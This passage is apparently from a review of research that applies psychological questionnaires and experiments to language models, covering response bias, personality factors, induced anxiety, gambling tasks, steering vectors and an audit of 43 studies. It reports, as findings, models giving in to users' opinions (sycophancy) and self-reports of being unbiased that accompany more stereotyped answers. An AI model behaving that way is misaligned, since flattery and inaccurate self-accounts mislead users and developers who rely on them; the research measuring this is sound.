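bias = (answer to the normal item + answer to the reversed item) ÷ 2 − 3

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

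Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 language models and compared them with 20,993 people. People who agreed with the normal neuroticism items tended to disagree with the reversed ones, so their average answers to the two kinds correlated at −0.82. Across the models, the correlation was +0.68. Under the equation above, bias accounts for (1 + correlation) ÷ 2 of the differences between respondents, or 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five models each gave the same number for every item.

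These shares describe differences between models, so they can't by themselves rule out a trait that every model has to the same degree. If training had made every model equally calm, the models would differ mainly in their bias, just as recorded heights of equally tall people would differ mainly because of measurement error. But such training should have moved the models' trait estimates well away from the midpoint, and Meyer and colleagues found them clustered near it on all five scales.

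Bias also explains why earlier studies found the questionnaires so reliable. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well items hang together. For n items with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

On scales with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61. Ten such items give an alpha of about 0.94, which psychologists would consider excellent. On scales with equal numbers of normal and reversed items, the average correlation was around zero. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks and found that the share of reversed items had a correlation of −0.95 with consistency in the models and −0.41 in people.

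Observing the models' choices instead of asking them questions did not help. Some of the 29 tests were gambling tasks, in which a model that prefers option B can look risk-seeking if the risky gamble is always B. The models' consistency also fell sharply on these tasks when the risky option switched between labels.

The bias is smaller in stronger models. The ten proprietary models were no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion, but ten models are too few for firm conclusions about current systems. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general eagerness to please does not explain the bias.

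Scoring a balanced questionnaire cancels the bias but can produce a misleading profile. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every item scores near the middle of every scale. Human averages in one reference sample were also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66. A model reported to have a "human-like" profile may therefore only have repeated one answer.

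### Looking for human factors

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) tested whether the factors found in people's questionnaire answers also appear in those of language models. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying how randomly the model chose its words, and compared them with answers from 365 people in the UK. They used two questionnaires, one with 60 items on six traits, including honesty-humility, and one with 42 items on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

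People's answers to the 60 items mostly grouped as the theory predicts, though the fit was only mediocre. The same analysis returned impossible correlations, greater than 1, for GPT-3.5 and found no solution for GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo's answers could not be analysed because some of them did not vary. When Peereboom and colleagues searched for any grouping, rather than the predicted one, the main factor for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reversed items. A response bias would produce this, because it pushes all the reversed items the same way once their scores are flipped.

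GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores also correlated positively with its honesty-humility scores (0.40, compared with −0.33 in people). It would be very strange for a respondent to become more honest and humble as it became more sadistic, so it is more plausible that the scores measured neither trait. A researcher who looked only at average scores would have missed this correlation and might have raised an alarm about the model's cruelty.

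This study's weakness, which Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge, is that it treats one model as a population. If one person answered a questionnaire 400 times, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and nobody would expect the Big Five to emerge from that variation. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, partly avoided the problem by telling three models to answer as 100 different characters. The five factors still did not appear, although GPT-4 separated normal from reversed items to some extent. All these models are now old, but the comparison across 56 newer and older models supports the same conclusion.

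*Is Machine Psychology Here?* (Löhn et al., 2024) audited 25 studies that gave psychological tests to language models. According to Schulz and Scheuber, most of these studies had skipped two basic checks: whether a test made for people works the same way in a language model, and whether the model had already seen the test's items in training.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did check this in *AI Psychometrics*, giving four models a 13-item survey about product recommendations on Amazon. The items covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use and whether the respondent will buy again. Items should correlate strongly with others on the same topic and less strongly with those on different topics. The models generally met these and other criteria, although LLaMA-2 fell short on the correlations within topics.

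All 13 items are positive statements, so the survey can't separate a favourable opinion from a habit of agreeing. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because it would have linked the answers on all topics equally. Another possible explanation is the method. To get varied answers, Li and colleagues began each run with a random answer to a random item, then had the model choose its most probable answer to each remaining item given all the earlier answers. A model given a 7 for "It is easy to understand product recommendations" will probably continue with a high number for "It is easy to understand how to use product recommendations". This shows that the models can predict which statements people tend to answer alike. The result is useful for testing "psychological reasoning", which was Li and colleagues' aim, but it doesn't show that a model finds Amazon's recommendations helpful.

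### Do the answers predict behaviour?

A personality score could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed how often it gave in to users' opinions.

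The Big Five make such a test hard to pass, because even in people they seldom correlate with specific behaviours above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked models how they intended to act in the task, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a card game that rewards risk up to a point. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The researchers ran each of 11 models under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, with the questions and the task either in one conversation or in separate ones.

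| Task | Correlation of self-report with behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations | Correlation of the behaviour with itself across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the models' intentions predicted their behaviour about as well as people's do, excluding the implicit bias task. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the other three tasks. But a model that has just written that it will resist a user's opinion can read that sentence when the opinion arrives. In separate conversations, the link between intentions and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports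 more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

The results are also only loosely comparable with those for people, because the human figures come from differences between people, whereas these come from differences between runs of a single model under changed settings. The negative correlation for implicit bias means that models which expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers, so a developer who asked a model whether it was biased would be badly misled. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. If both positive and negative correlations count as support, the theory is harder to refute.

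*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between self-report and behaviour even with a questionnaire designed for language models. Items that make no sense for a machine, such as the one about parties, might therefore be only part of the problem. At present, a model's personality profile looks like a person's but lacks the relations between trait, answers and behaviour that make a person's profile informative. Models can still have lasting tendencies. Their implicit bias, which researchers measured from the models' behaviour, was almost perfectly stable across conversations.

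### Anxiety after a story

Questionnaires about states look more promising, because an experimenter can try to change the state and see whether the score follows. In *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a 20-item clinical questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. According to Schulz and Scheuber, GPT-4 scored in the range for no or low anxiety when given the questionnaire alone, and in the range for high anxiety when it was first given a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell to between the two earlier scores, which Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed to the relaxation exercise.

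In *Large Language Models as Experimental Systems in Human Psychopathology*, Wekenborg and colleagues (2026) used written scenarios to induce what they called emotional states, such as sadness and anxiety, in several language models, which then rated the intensity of each state. A mindfulness exercise, also given as text, lowered the ratings. They therefore proposed trying psychological treatments on language models before testing them on patients. They argued that a rat can inform research on schizophrenia without having delusions, and that a language model might be similarly informative. They conceded that their models may have been following an expected narrative.

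The comparison is difficult because a language model, unlike a rat, has been trained on clinical textbooks, the questionnaires themselves and many accounts of how people feel after an ambush or a breathing exercise. Schulz and Scheuber therefore ran the forecast test described earlier on the anxiety experiment. They showed the texts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which comes from GPT-4's developer, and asked what a person who had read them would score. All three responded that they did not know the study, but they correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after the relaxation texts.

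The experiment's main results therefore can't distinguish a state like anxiety from a continuation of the text. The motivation ratings have the same weakness.

Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, GPT-4's score also fell after it was given a vacuum cleaner manual, which Ben-Zion and colleagues had included as a neutral text. That fall did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on newer models, so it may have been specific to GPT-4 or due to chance. The other result was a drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's score after the relaxation texts, which was larger than any forecast and recurred in repeated runs. This drop still needs an explanation, which may have nothing to do with relaxation. For example, the model's developer may have trained it to describe itself as calm.

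The forecast also has limits. The models predicted the two main effects but not the score in each condition. A model that can't describe a study may still have been trained on the study's results. Schulz and Scheuber have so far applied the test to only one published experiment.

Wekenborg and colleagues did not predict the mindfulness result, but their own data give a reason for caution. The mindfulness text also lowered ratings by more than half in models with no induced state. If the text reduced every rating by 60%, a model that rated its sadness at 80 would drop to 32, which looks like relief, but a model that started at 20 would also drop, to 8. To show that the exercise relieves an induced state, the researchers would need to find a proportionally larger fall than the same text produces in a model with no induced state.

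Treatment trials on language models could be useful even if the models feel nothing. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using each trial to forecast how patients will respond, which researchers can then check against human trials. The ability to reproduce the literature well makes a model good at forecasting, but it also makes the model a poor experimental subject.

### Chatbots at a slot machine

A questionnaire after a story involves no action by the model. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an animal experiment, because each chatbot set its own bets on a slot machine and won or lost accordingly. The machine was set so that players lose money on average. For example, a machine that pays three times the stake on 30% of spins returns an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of each dollar bet, so a player who understands the odds and wants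 to keep the money should stop.

The researchers called chatbots addicted when they kept betting. In half of the prompt versions, however, the instructions also included a suggestion that the gambling machine might have hidden patterns. People with gambling problems often believe in such patterns, and Schulz and Scheuber note that the reasoning scored as "illusion of control" was most prominent with these prompts. A chatbot that looks for a pattern after being told there might be one is responding reasonably to misleading information.

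Removing the hint would help, but the chatbot's context would still contain the record of wins and losses, and human writing contains many stories of gamblers who raise their bets to win back their losses. Researchers could show models from other companies this record up to a certain spin and ask them to predict the next bet. If those models predicted that the chatbot would chase its losses, the bets would be no better as evidence than the anxiety scores.

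Even if a chatbot placed bets that nobody could forecast, the bets would not show which theory of gambling explains them. One theory is that the urge to recover losses overrides the gambler's own estimate of what the next bet is worth, and another is that the estimate itself is wrong. Researchers could begin to tell these apart by asking the chatbot for the odds before each bet. An accurate estimate followed by a large bet would fit the first theory better, although the odds a chatbot states may not be the ones that guide its choice.

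### Changing an emotion from inside

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by changing the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the prompt. They often use a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they add to this activity while the model runs. To make one for fear, they might average the activity over many frightening texts and subtract the average over neutral ones. If two of the numbers average 0.9 and 0.2 for frightening texts, and 0.3 and 0.4 for neutral ones, the corresponding numbers in the vector are 0.6 and −0.2. Adding the vector while the model reads an ordinary request pushes the activity towards the pattern for fear.

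Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, describe two dimensions of emotion, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how stirred up it is). Emotions lie roughly in a circle along these dimensions, as in a well-known theory of human feeling, and the researchers used the dimensions to control several kinds of behaviour. Honarmand and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Valuation in Large Language Models*, used an intervention to induce what they call anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure common in depression. Schulz and Scheuber cite both as cases in which a model kept its skills but changed its choices.

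Such an experiment can supply evidence that no questionnaire can, because extrapolation can't explain a difference between runs with the same prompt. Researchers can also test whether one internal variable has several effects, as hunger does. If a single vector made a model describe ambiguous events as threatening, avoid risky options and give up sooner on a hard problem, that would be much better evidence of a fear-like state than the answers to a 20-item questionnaire.

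Representing an emotion is different from being in it. A reader can recognise that a character in a ghost story is terrified without feeling afraid, and a model also has to represent fear to follow the story. Vectors made from texts about emotion may therefore encode only a description of it, and adding a fear vector may only make the model portray a frightened character. The persona tests described earlier would help rule this out, and adding a random vector of the same size would be a useful control for general damage to the model.

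A stronger experiment would begin with events that contain no emotional words. Researchers could give an agent tools that fail repeatedly without explanation, and measure whether its internal activity moves along the direction they had identified with distress. If it did, and the agent also became more hesitant, they could repeat the same failures while holding activity along that direction at its usual level. If the hesitation then disappeared, this would show that the failures had affected behaviour through this variable. In an animal, the word "anxiety" refers to this kind of relation between cause, state and behaviour, and the present studies show only the link from state to behaviour.

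### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber examined how far the whole literature meets the cause, alternatives and correspondence criteria described earlier. Of the 43 studies they collected, 31 applied a psychiatric term to a machine, and the other 12 used emotion terms or neither kind of term.

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Fully showed what kind of change occurred, whether it lasted and that the history caused it | 11 |
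| Partly showed this, most often with only a questionnaire score or an output | 25 |
| Induced a state but left extrapolation from training text untested | 27 |
| Induced a state that extrapolation could not explain, because of the design | 9 |
| Induced no state and measured models as they were | 7 |

No study of a machine trained on text had ruled out extrapolation by a test. This does not count heavily against the studies, because Schulz and Scheuber proposed the forecast and the told copy themselves, and earlier researchers could hardly have run these tests. It is more telling that in 13 studies the researchers' own data supported some other explanation. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the prompt was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

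Extrapolation cannot explain nine of the states, because either the agent had never trained on text or every condition received the same input. Six of the nine come from research on agents that learn by trial and error. For example, Nikishin and colleagues found that agents that had trained too heavily on their earliest experiences learned the rest of their task worse than identical agents with normal training. The change is real and lasting, but nobody has matched it to a theory of any human condition, and Nikishin and colleagues did not try to.

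Only three studies compare rival theories of a human condition. Fradkin and colleagues compared two explanations of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither alone fitted their results. Chalmers and colleagues compared the idea that depression comes from a loss of connections between neurons with theories based on reward, but they counted symptoms in their simulated agents without first working out what each theory predicted. The third is Schulz's yoked experiment, which had no told copy. So the literature contains machines with changes that text can't explain and detailed theories of human disorders, but very few experiments combine the two.

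The audit's method also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, rated every study using Schulz and Scheuber's codebook, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, independently rated them again. The two agreed on the class of 41 of the 43 studies, but less often on whether a study had ruled out other explanations, which is harder to judge. No human coder has checked the ratings, and the two models may make the same mistakes. The main search used psychiatric terms, which researchers in AI safety and reinforcement learning seldom use, so the audit probably missed relevant work in both fields.

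Schulz is also an author of both the audit and one of the three studies that compare theories, though the audit classes that study's result as untested. Schulz and Scheuber have published the passage behind every rating, so independent readers could check the 43 studies without starting from scratch.
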